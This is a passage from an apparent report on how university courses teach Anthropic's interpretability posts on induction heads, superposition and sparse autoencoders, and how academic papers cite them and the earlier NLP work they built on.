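These lags are upper limits, because an earlier course may have left no trace online. The 33-month lag for the framework paper looks especially doubtful, since its sequel was taught in Austin within about a year. It is probably less of an accident that Boston College, USC and Northeastern University all taught Anthropic's posts within a few weeks of one another in autumn 2024, shortly after the first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop.

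Independent programmes took up this work sooner than universities did. BlueDot, a non-profit that runs courses on AI safety, included the superposition paper in *Interpretability*, a unit of its 2023 alignment course. Its more advanced course adds Redwood's paper on capacity, in *Interpretability (201)*. These programmes recruit people who already want to work on AI safety, so they are weak evidence of academic uptake, but their teaching material reaches universities. Northeastern students recommend an illustrated explanation of induction heads by Callum McDougall, who also developed much of the curriculum of ARENA, a training programme for AI safety engineers.

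### Selected pages in Chicago

In spring 2026 the University of Chicago taught an advanced course on interpretability, alignment and AI agents. For 1 April, students read everything in the framework paper before its section on two-layer transformers, and the induction heads post through its "Arguments".

Both papers are very long, so an instructor has good reason to cut them. But Chicago's cuts removed the two-layer section, where Elhage and colleagues introduced induction heads and checked the circuit in a model's weights. Students therefore learned about induction heads from the 2022 post, in which Olsson and colleagues make a much broader claim. The assigned part of that post also ends before the comments from outside researchers.

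A week later the class read *Toy Models of Superposition*, *Towards Monosemanticity* and OpenAI's paper on top-k autoencoders by Gao and colleagues. The OpenAI paper is peer-reviewed and contains some of the best evidence of what autoencoders miss, but its purpose is to improve the method. None of the 2025 papers that compared autoencoders with simpler methods was on the reading list, although all had been out for about a year.

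Chicago treated research on locating facts inside GPT models differently. On 30 March, students read a well-known paper on the subject together with *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, which challenges that line of work. The schedule stars both, along with the two Anthropic papers for 1 April. The paper on function vectors, which complicates the account of induction heads, was listed for 25 March without a star.

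Much of the criticism is therefore left to the students. Short quizzes check that they have understood the readings, and in an exercise called "Roast or Toast" they either criticise a paper or propose an extension. A student who chose to criticise *Towards Monosemanticity* would have to find later tests of its claims on their own. The schedule labels an essay on AI risk as a blog post but cites Anthropic's posts in the same way as conference papers. This is weak evidence that the course treats the posts as equivalent to papers, since another blog post on the list also has no label.

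### A student handbook at Northeastern

In autumn 2024, David Bau's class at Northeastern collaborated on a class handbook, Bau Lab's *The Structure and Interpretation of Deep Networks*. Its chapters record what students thought of the readings.

Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024), in *Formulation*, cover the framework paper and two academic papers. One is a primer that tries to standardise the field's notation. The other, by Dar, Geva and others, extends the analysis to the feedforward layers, which Anthropic had mostly set aside. Loftus and colleagues remark that Anthropic's posts focus on toy models and intuition, and ask the class whether this is better to read than the primer's more concrete style. They also point out that a model has more tokens than dimensions, so the tokens' starting vectors can't all be at right angles, and ask whether this matters. The superposition paper addresses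 a similar problem, although the chapter doesn't mention it.

Demidov and Goswami's (2024) chapter of 10 October, in *Induction*, pairs the induction heads post with the ICML paper by Singh and colleagues. Each student adds a personal verdict. Nikita Demidov found the post engaging and liked its tables showing how well each argument applies to each kind of model, but doubted that the in-context learning score is very informative about concrete tasks. Four months later, Yin and Steinhardt's experiments showed that this doubt was justified.

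Demidov thought the second paper helped because it measures few-shot prediction, but it helps less than this suggests because a network can solve the paper's task just by copying a label from the prompt. Prajnan Goswami was more accurate in cautioning that the experiments can't guarantee that induction heads form in the same way for more complex tasks, such as multi-step reasoning. Together, the two papers gave students a peer-reviewed account of how induction heads form, but didn't test whether these heads explain most in-context learning in large models.

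Demidov also wrote that the hardest part was understanding the mechanism, and an error in the chapter supports this. In its informal explanation, the previous-token head recalls that "sat" followed "cat", but the induction head does that.

Bau's class has since become more ambitious. In spring 2026, it put doctoral students from other fields in teams with computer scientists to write papers aimed at venues such as NeurIPS, ICLR or ICML (Northeastern University, 2026).

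### Criticism on the reading list

Another Northeastern course, CS7180 *Actionable Interpretability* (2026), offers the clearest pairing of a claim with a test. Its session on sparse autoencoders has two main readings. One, listed as "Extracting interpretable features", is apparently *Scaling Monosemanticity*. In the other, Heap and colleagues report that automated interpretability scores hardly distinguish trained transformers from random ones. One student presents the readings, a second argues for their strengths and a third, as "Reviewer 2", criticises them. The following week, the class read a paper on statistical tests of circuits, the third-prize winner at the 2024 workshop. A later paper on induction heads is only a bonus reading.

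Surya Ganguli's Stanford course, *Applied Physics 293 Explainable AI*, takes a similar approach. Its undated reading list cites work from as late as September 2025. It lists two forum posts directly under the framework paper: *One-layer transformers aren't equivalent to a set of skip-trigrams* and *Some common confusion about induction heads*. The superposition and monosemanticity papers share a section with work on evaluating autoencoders and on the "illusions" they can produce, so a student who reads the whole section will meet the method and doubts about it together. The list is far too long for one term and doesn't indicate which readings matter most.

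The 2025–26 graduate course at Tel Aviv makes little use of the posts. Geva and Gottesman (2025), in *Interpretability of Large Language Models*, list 22 main papers, none of them from the Transformer Circuits Thread, and 27 optional readings, which include the induction heads post. Students learn about sparse autoencoders from Cunningham and colleagues. They learn about induction heads from Singh and colleagues, nine weeks after the session with the optional post. A week entitled "Neurons (are they the right unit?)" starts from Gurnee and colleagues' study of neurons in real language models. Students therefore get Anthropic's ideas mainly through academic papers, which makes it easier to teach the ideas without the posts' broadest claims. The selection on autoencoders is fairly favourable and includes an optional paper that defends their use for steering.

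The Tel Aviv course partly modelled its format on Jia's course at USC, in which students played roles. For *Scaling Monosemanticity*, one student had to write a review in the format used by a computational linguistics conference, including a soundness score from 1 to 5. A student in the role of "archaeologist" had to find at least three earlier related papers, including one that the post did not cite. The post had not been refereed, so the review gave it something like a referee's report, though a student wrote it and Anthropic did not reply.

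Even the more critical courses omit some criticism. The lists from Chicago, Tel Aviv, CS7180 and Applied Physics 293 all leave out Yin and Steinhardt's comparison of induction heads with function-vector heads, the AxBench steering tests and the probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues. All three had been available since early 2025, and they bear most directly on whether the posts' main claims hold and whether the methods are useful.

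### Lectures that present the findings as settled

Robert Minneker gave a survey lecture, *Interpretability* (Minneker, 2026), for a natural language processing course at the University of Washington on 26 February 2026. Four of its five key references are from Anthropic. Minneker calls the induction circuit the mechanistic basis of in-context learning, and groups induction heads with other circuits as "real, validated, causal findings". That description fits small attention-only models well, but the causal evidence for large language models is much weaker. Minneker also calls sparse autoencoders a breakthrough, but the slides cite none of the peer-reviewed tests of them.

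Some course slides also contain errors. One credits *Towards Monosemanticity* with finding thousands of features in Claude, but Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer. Another lists induction heads under one-layer circuits and shows the previous-token head acting at the second occurrence of the repeated token, which is too late. A later slide correctly describes how the two heads work together across layers.

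Minneker is more careful about the field as a whole. The lecture ranks kinds of evidence from behavioural tests up to causal tracing, and its list of open problems includes whether autoencoders fully resolve superposition and how to check that a circuit is real. Students also vote on whether claims such as "SAE features correspond to human-interpretable concepts" are established, open or wishful thinking, though the slides don't show them the evidence against these claims beforehand.

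Other lecturers vary in how much credit and caution they give. Undated slides from UMass Amherst use the neurons in *Towards Monosemanticity* to illustrate the statement that most neurons have no clear meaning. A single layer of 512 neurons is thin evidence for such a broad statement, which several papers disputed in 2026. Zhong (2026), in *Out-of-distribution generalization, induction heads*, credits Anthropic and OpenAI with pioneering mechanistic interpretability but warns that it becomes difficult as models grow. The University of Cambridge (2025) told master's students not to expect a systematic process they could easily apply.

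Some courses use the posts mainly as an introduction to practical work. *Mechanistic interpretability for uncovering world models* (Carcassi, 2025), a four-week master's project in Amsterdam, lists the framework paper as its only starting reference. Students apply ready-made software, including sparse autoencoders, and according to the description, understanding the techniques in detail is not the goal. All groups study the same small model, trained on a simple environment such as a maze, and compare their independent findings, so conflicting results could still expose weak methods.

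More than 200 people applied for the first offering of Stanford's CS221M in spring 2026, according to Stanford (2026). The course covers sparse autoencoders but emphasises causal methods, and every paper named in its schedule is about those methods. Guest lecturers included Neel Nanda, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic and Naomi Saphra, so students could hear both from people who developed the ideas and from a critic. In Stanford's *CS 221M Mechanistic Interpretability Syllabus*, 75% of the grade depends on reimplementing and explaining a key figure from a published paper. Rebuilding a result is a good way to discover its hidden assumptions, but projects are graded on whether the figure was replicated, which gives students a reason to avoid figures that might not replicate.

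### Plans and records

The table covers the courses whose pages name particular posts.

| Course | Term and level | Anthropic posts | Test or criticism beside them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durrett, Austin | Spring 2023 | Induction heads | Rival explanations |
| Grigsby, Boston College | Autumn 2024, graduate and advanced undergraduate | Framework, superposition | None in the weekly record |
| Jia, USC | Autumn 2024, research students | *Scaling Monosemanticity* | Students' own reviews |
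| Bau Lab, Northeastern | Autumn 2024 | Framework, induction heads | Singh and colleagues |
| Geva and Gottesman, Tel Aviv | 2025–26, graduate | Induction heads (optional) | Singh and colleagues, in a later week |
| Carcassi, Amsterdam | 2025–26, master's | Framework | None |
| Ganguli, Stanford | Undated | Framework, induction heads, superposition, both monosemanticity posts | Forum corrections, evaluations of autoencoders |
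| Northeastern University, CS7180 | Spring 2026, special topics | Induction heads, probably *Scaling Monosemanticity* | Heap and colleagues; an assigned critic |
| Minneker, Washington | Winter 2026 | Framework, induction heads, both monosemanticity posts | None; open problems on the slides |
| University of Chicago | Spring 2026, advanced | Framework and induction heads (in part), superposition, *Towards Monosemanticity* | Gao and colleagues; students' own critiques |

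Seminars mostly examine the posts' claims, though they rely more on students' own objections than on published tests. Survey lectures tend to treat the posts as background. The sample is small, mostly from the United States, and favours instructors who work in the field and put their materials online. Slides also leave out what the lecturer said, and courses graded on participation alone, such as the University of Utah's weekly seminar, produce little written evidence of what students thought of the readings.

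Reading lists also show only what instructors planned to cover. Grigsby, unusually, published both a list of intended references and a weekly record headed "What we actually did". The list has four Anthropic posts, but only the framework and superposition papers appear in the record. The record also describes a more critical approach than the list suggests. The class worked out a partial explanation of the framework paper's statement that transformers with no layers model bigram statistics and, before turning to superposition, asked what it means for a neuron to be aligned with a human concept.

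## How papers cite the posts and the work that came before them

A conference paper that cites a post needs a reference that names the place of publication. Researchers cite Anthropic's posts as articles in a journal called "Transformer Circuits Thread", as preprints with an arXiv number, or as blog posts. The choice affects how formal a work looks and whether databases count the citation. References also show whom researchers credit for an idea, and specialists in natural language processing (NLP) have complained that mechanistic interpretability researchers overlook earlier work.

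### Journal, preprint or blog post

Many authors copy references from the web as BibTeX records, short blocks of text that typesetting software turns into a bibliography. Anthropic supplies these records with its full papers. The records for *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al.) and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.) have the type "article" and, like the one for the induction heads post, name the website as the journal. Standard bibliography styles then print the website's name in italics, as they would print *Nature*.

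BibBase, a service for publishing bibliographies, lists the superposition paper by Elhage and colleagues as type "misc" and links to the arXiv copy. Two correct citations of the paper can therefore look like references to different kinds of publication.

In their reference list, Saphra and Wiegreffe label *Towards Monosemanticity* a "Transformer Circuits Thread Blogpost" but cite *Toy Models of Superposition* by its arXiv number. Anthropic published both on the same site without peer review, though only *Toy Models* also has an arXiv copy. A reader who trusts preprints more than blog posts would wrongly infer from these citations that *Toy Models* is of higher quality.

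The two versions of the superposition paper also differ in content. Elhage and colleagues put it on arXiv on 21 September 2022, a week after the post, and have not updated that copy. They kept adding to the web page, which now discusses the sparse autoencoder work Conjecture published that December. A citation by arXiv number leads to the older text, which gives less credit to other researchers.

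*Understanding AI from the Inside*, co-written by Naomi Saphra, colours citations to peer-reviewed papers and books orange, and citations to preprints, technical reports, workshop papers and blog posts green. It advises caution with the green citations but says they are not automatically lower in quality, since some of these works may have had substantial internal review. Readers learn more from the colours than from the usual citation forms. However, the scheme groups workshop papers with web posts, even though anonymous reviewers could have rejected only the workshop papers.

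### What the citations are for

A paper can cite a post as background, use its method or test one of its claims. Ten refereed papers on Anthropic's ideas divide fairly evenly between these uses:

| Paper | Venue | Anthropic post | Main use of the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | ICLR 2023 | Induction heads | Background: why recall tasks matter |
| Gurnee and colleagues | TMLR 2023 | Superposition | Claim under test: real models use superposition |
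| Cunningham and colleagues | ICLR 2024 | Superposition | Background: the problem to solve |
| Singh and colleagues | ICML 2024 | Induction heads | Background: a known mechanism whose formation they study |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | NeurIPS 2024 | *Towards Monosemanticity* | Method: the baseline to improve on |
| Gao and colleagues | ICLR 2025 | *Towards Monosemanticity* | Method: the baseline to improve on |
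| Leask and colleagues | ICLR 2025 | *Towards Monosemanticity* | Claim under test: there may be an ideal set of features |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | ICML 2025 | Update of October 2024 | Claim under test: autoencoder features make better classifiers |
| Liu and colleagues | NeurIPS 2025 | Superposition | Method: the toy network |
| Minder and colleagues | NeurIPS 2025 | Crosscoders | Method: the crosscoder, with a different sparsity rule |

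All ten engage closely with a post, so the table under-represents passing mentions, which are probably far more common.

Background citations vary in how carefully they report a claim. Singh and colleagues write in their abstract that induction heads "may be critical" for in-context learning, and use the phrase "robust evidence" only for the existence of the heads. This is a fair reading of the 2022 post. Fu and colleagues cite the same post for a view about performance on recall tasks, but its hypothesis was about attention heads.

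Saphra and Wiegreffe cite Cunningham and colleagues alongside Anthropic when they introduce sparse autoencoders, as does *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Both date *Towards Monosemanticity* to 2023, when Anthropic posted it, and the paper by Cunningham and colleagues to 2024, when it appeared at ICLR. These dates make Anthropic's work look earlier, but Cunningham and colleagues released their preprint a few weeks before Anthropic's post.

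Citing several works together can also make it unclear which one showed a result. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites Cunningham and colleagues, *Towards Monosemanticity* and *Scaling Monosemanticity* together for the statement that autoencoders extract millions of features. Of the three, only *Scaling Monosemanticity* used dictionaries of that size. The survey also cites Cunningham and colleagues for feature extraction "at billion-parameter scale", but the larger of their two models had 410 million parameters. In both cases a refereed paper appears to support a result that comes from an unrefereed post.

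### Why citation counts are unreliable

Chris Olah's entry in a database of computer science authors lists at least 21 papers between 2015 and 2025. It includes the posts on induction heads and superposition under "CoRR", the name of arXiv's computer science section. It omits the 2021 framework paper and *Towards Monosemanticity*, which Olah also co-wrote but which have no arXiv copy. A citation count based on this list would therefore miss every citation to those two.

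Data Leverage References, a shared reference database, has a record for the framework paper by Elhage and colleagues. The record lists the venue as "Transformer Circuits Thread" and includes the notes "Not yet verified" and "Not found in external databases". It names only the first ten of the paper's 25 authors, so a search for Olah wouldn't find it.

Duplicate records are another problem. Awesome LLM Papers, an online index, has two entries for the induction heads paper by Olsson and colleagues, one listing 57 citations and the other 62. The correct total was 62 at the later date if both entries copied the same running count at different times, or 119 if each counted different citing papers. The index doesn't date the figures, so neither is a usable measure of the paper's influence.

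A trustworthy citation count would need a date and would have to combine the web and arXiv versions, counting only once any paper that cites both. Counting is harder for posts without an arXiv copy, because databases have to build their records from other papers' reference lists, where authors may describe the same post differently.

Literature surveys run into similar difficulties. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) searched three research databases for *Unboxing the Black Box* and noted that these don't list the many mechanistic interpretability results on blogs and forums. A rough early search of one of them, Web of Science, for "mechanistic interpretability" and "machine learning" together returned 23 publications for 2024, though the ICML workshop alone accepted 93 papers that year. Some of the missing work may use other terms, and many workshop papers never become formal publications. Searching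 for "mechanistic interpretability" alone returns too much, including studies of mechanisms in biology, physics and engineering.

The 2026 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* has broader inclusion rules. Besides peer-reviewed papers, it includes preprints and technical reports that contain tools or experiments, but it excludes editorials and non-technical position papers. Anthropic's posts can qualify under these rules, but the reviewers then have to judge for themselves how far to trust each result.

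### Two communities

By 2016, NLP researchers were publishing detailed studies of what language models learn. In their history of the field, Saphra and Wiegreffe describe how this community grew, gaining its own workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018 and its own track at ACL, the main NLP conference, in 2020.

Mechanistic interpretability began separately, in computer vision. Interpretability there mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's decision. Olah coined the term to distinguish the study of circuits from these maps, whose reliability researchers were increasingly questioning. The approach was new in vision, but when the Circuits researchers turned to language models in 2021, other researchers were already studying those models' neurons, attention heads and internal representations, sometimes by changing them to see the effect.

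For about two years, mechanistic and NLP researchers had little contact. Until mid-2023, mechanistic researchers shared most of their work on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, in Discord and Slack groups, or at invitation-only workshops. Some people in AI safety opposed publication because they thought it would advance dangerous capabilities, while others wanted more engagement with academics. Because NLP researchers were absent from the forums, mechanistic researchers may have assumed they weren't interested, but many NLP researchers didn't know the community existed.

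When mechanistic interpretability papers began to appear at conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media that the papers ignored earlier work. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one paper failed to engage with about five years of research, including direct precedents and better baselines. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Others said that particular findings were not new.

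These posts are good evidence of frustration but weaker evidence against Anthropic. Belinkov was writing about another group's paper on controlling models through their representations. Other complaints concerned probing, word meanings and the shapes that features form. None of the complaints that Saphra and Wiegreffe quote mentions Anthropic's posts on superposition, induction heads or autoencoders by name.

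They also give a more specific example of misplaced credit. Activation patching means copying activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda credited it to a paper from the same year on editing facts in language models, but two other groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Popular tutorials often start their reading on language models in 2021 or 2022, so newcomers who rely on them may not know of earlier work to cite.

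Even this history has been miscited. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka cite Saphra and Wiegreffe as saying that the two communities shared the goal of AI safety, but Saphra and Wiegreffe described fears of existential risk as one of the things that set the mechanistic community apart.

### Superposition before 2022

"Feature superposition isn't a novel idea", Elhage and colleagues write in the introduction to their 2022 post. The earliest work they know of in artificial neural networks is by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues, on words with several meanings. A word embedding gives each word a single vector, so the vector for "bank" has to serve for both rivers and money. Arora and colleagues suggested that it is a mixture of the vectors for the separate meanings:

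v(bank) ≈ a · v(riverside) + b · v(finance)

They extended this to a large set of "atoms of discourse", with each word using only a few of them. This anticipates both superposition and the use of sparsity to undo it.

The older idea of a distributed representation, in which many neurons share the work of representing something, is also close to superposition. Elhage and colleagues point out that the term has two meanings. Suppose that a network has to represent sixteen items, made up of four shapes in four colours. It could do so in three ways:

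- With sixteen neurons, each item can have its own.
- With eight, there can be one neuron for each shape and one for each colour.
- With four, each item can have its own pattern of on and off, since 2⁴ = 16.

Researchers have called both the eight-neuron and the four-neuron codes distributed. The eight-neuron code separates independent features, while the four-neuron code represents more items than it has neurons. Only the second property corresponds to superposition, and a network can have either property without the other.

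Elhage and colleagues claimed only to have directly demonstrated superposition in a trained network whose true features are known, and to have offered a theory of when it occurs. They knew of no earlier unambiguous demonstration. Their claim is consistent with the earlier work, and the toy model is also the part of the post that later theorists used.

They thank Trenton Bricken and Manjari Narayan for pointing out related work they had missed. After publication they added further connections that readers sent in, though they admit they don't understand this later work well enough to review it in detail. The omissions were easy to correct on a website, but a referee might have caught some of them beforehand.

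### Dictionary learning before 2023

Sparse autoencoders have a longer history. *Understanding AI from the Inside* traces them to decades of research on sparse coding, including a 1996 paper by Olshausen and Field. In the notation of Elhage and colleagues, the problem is to find two matrices such that

H ≈ A · B

Each row of H is the network's activation vector for one input. Each row of B is the direction of one feature, and A contains the strengths, most of which must be zero. Classic algorithms alternate between finding sparse strengths for the current directions and improving the directions for the current strengths. Neuroscientists usually think of biological neurons as a sparse code for what an animal perceives. Interpretability researchers instead treat the network's neurons as the dense data and look for a sparse code behind them.

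Bricken and colleagues say that their decomposition "is not new". They describe the autoencoder's encoder as an approximation to sparse coding that takes less computation, because it estimates all the features' strengths in one step instead of searching for the best ones. Bruno Olshausen was among those who commented on their draft.

The post also cites earlier NLP research. Subramanian and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on word embeddings in 2018, and Panigrahi and colleagues decomposed embeddings with a different method in 2019. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite the same two papers as evidence that NLP researchers had long been interested in sparse codes. The complaint that mechanistic researchers ignored such work therefore doesn't apply to this post.

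The closest precedent is by Yun and colleagues, who applied dictionary learning to the residual stream of a 12-layer transformer. Bricken and colleagues describe the resulting dictionary as undercomplete, meaning it has fewer features than the stream has dimensions. Anthropic's method is meant to recover more features than dimensions, which an undercomplete dictionary can't do. How much the 2023 post added depends a good deal on whether this description is accurate. Because it is one team's account of another's work, it is worth checking against the original paper.

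In one of the post's practical additions, Bricken and colleagues let the encoder and decoder learn different directions, which helps to distinguish similar features. Suppose two features have the decoder directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and only the first is present, at strength 1. An encoder that reuses these directions gives the features scores of 1 and 0.8, as if both were present. If it uses (0, 5/3) for the second feature instead, that feature scores 0 when only the first is present and 0.6 × 5/3 = 1 when only the second is. Bricken and colleagues found that their trained encoders' directions for similar features were further apart than the decoders' directions, much as in this example.

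They also used other people's results as evidence. Their dictionaries contained features for "prime factors" and for French, which resemble neurons Gurnee and colleagues had found in other models, and a German feature like one Logan Smith had described in a forum post. Such matches make it less likely that the features are accidents of one model or training run.

A more serious version of the complaint is that researchers cited earlier work without learning from its mistakes. In 2018 and 2019, NLP researchers had found that poorly designed probes could seem to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. Bricken and colleagues did run a comparable control, using the transformer with its weights shuffled. They report in an appendix that the shuffled transformer's features had a higher median automated interpretability score than the trained one's, but a lower median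 once they excluded single-token features.

Many later papers still relied on automated scores. The weakness Heap and colleagues examined in 2025 had been public since October 2023, in the appendix of a post that much of the field cited.

Some of the best evidence that the work on induction heads was new comes from critics. NLP researchers had already described individual attention heads with predictable patterns, but Saphra and Wiegreffe say the induction heads work went further because it explained how pairs of heads interact.

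### New questions, people and attention

Defenders of the posts can also point to the interest and research that followed them. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the mechanistic community with interpretability's new popularity and with bringing in students, grants and researchers from outside NLP. Many NLP researchers began calling their own work mechanistic to show that they were taking part in the same discussion. Saphra and Wiegreffe list eleven works from 2024 that followed *Towards Monosemanticity* as an example of how Anthropic sets the agenda. One of the eleven is a tweet announcing a set of autoencoders, so academics also cite informal sources when news appears there first.

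Not all of the attention was new, however. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) studied how interpretability and analysis research influenced NLP. They started with all papers at ACL and EMNLP, another leading NLP conference, from 2018 to 2023, and added every paper that these cited or were cited by, for a total of 185,384. Interpretability papers at the two conferences rose from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, the fastest growth of any track in the comparison. The mechanistic community published mostly elsewhere in those years, so its posts probably explain little of this growth.

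Mosbach and colleagues compared tracks by the probability that a random paper from one has more citations than a random paper from another in the same year. This keeps a few famous papers from dominating the result. If three papers in one track have 1, 2 and 300 citations and three in another have 5, 6 and 7, the first track's average is 101 and the second's is 6, but the first track's paper has more citations in only three of the nine possible pairs, or 33%. On this measure, a 2023 interpretability paper had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than one on machine translation, and only the tracks on ethics and on large language models did better than interpretability. Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the subfield.

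The study is limited evidence about Anthropic's posts because it measures a subfield of NLP rather than the posts, and because a classifier with moderate accuracy assigned most of the papers to their tracks.

Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. Of that group, 60% said work on interpretability gave them research ideas. Most respondents thought progress in NLP would have been possible but slower without interpretability research. People who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than others did, perhaps because they knew more of the field's ordinary papers, not just the famous ones. The researchers recruited respondents partly through their own networks, which probably favoured people who already valued the field.

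Mosbach and colleagues also read influential papers to see how they used the interpretability work they cited. Many new methods built on interpretability findings, but the most influential papers outside the field tended to cite such findings without being driven by them. Likewise, even if one of Anthropic's posts has a high and accurate citation count, most of the papers citing it might have been much the same without it.
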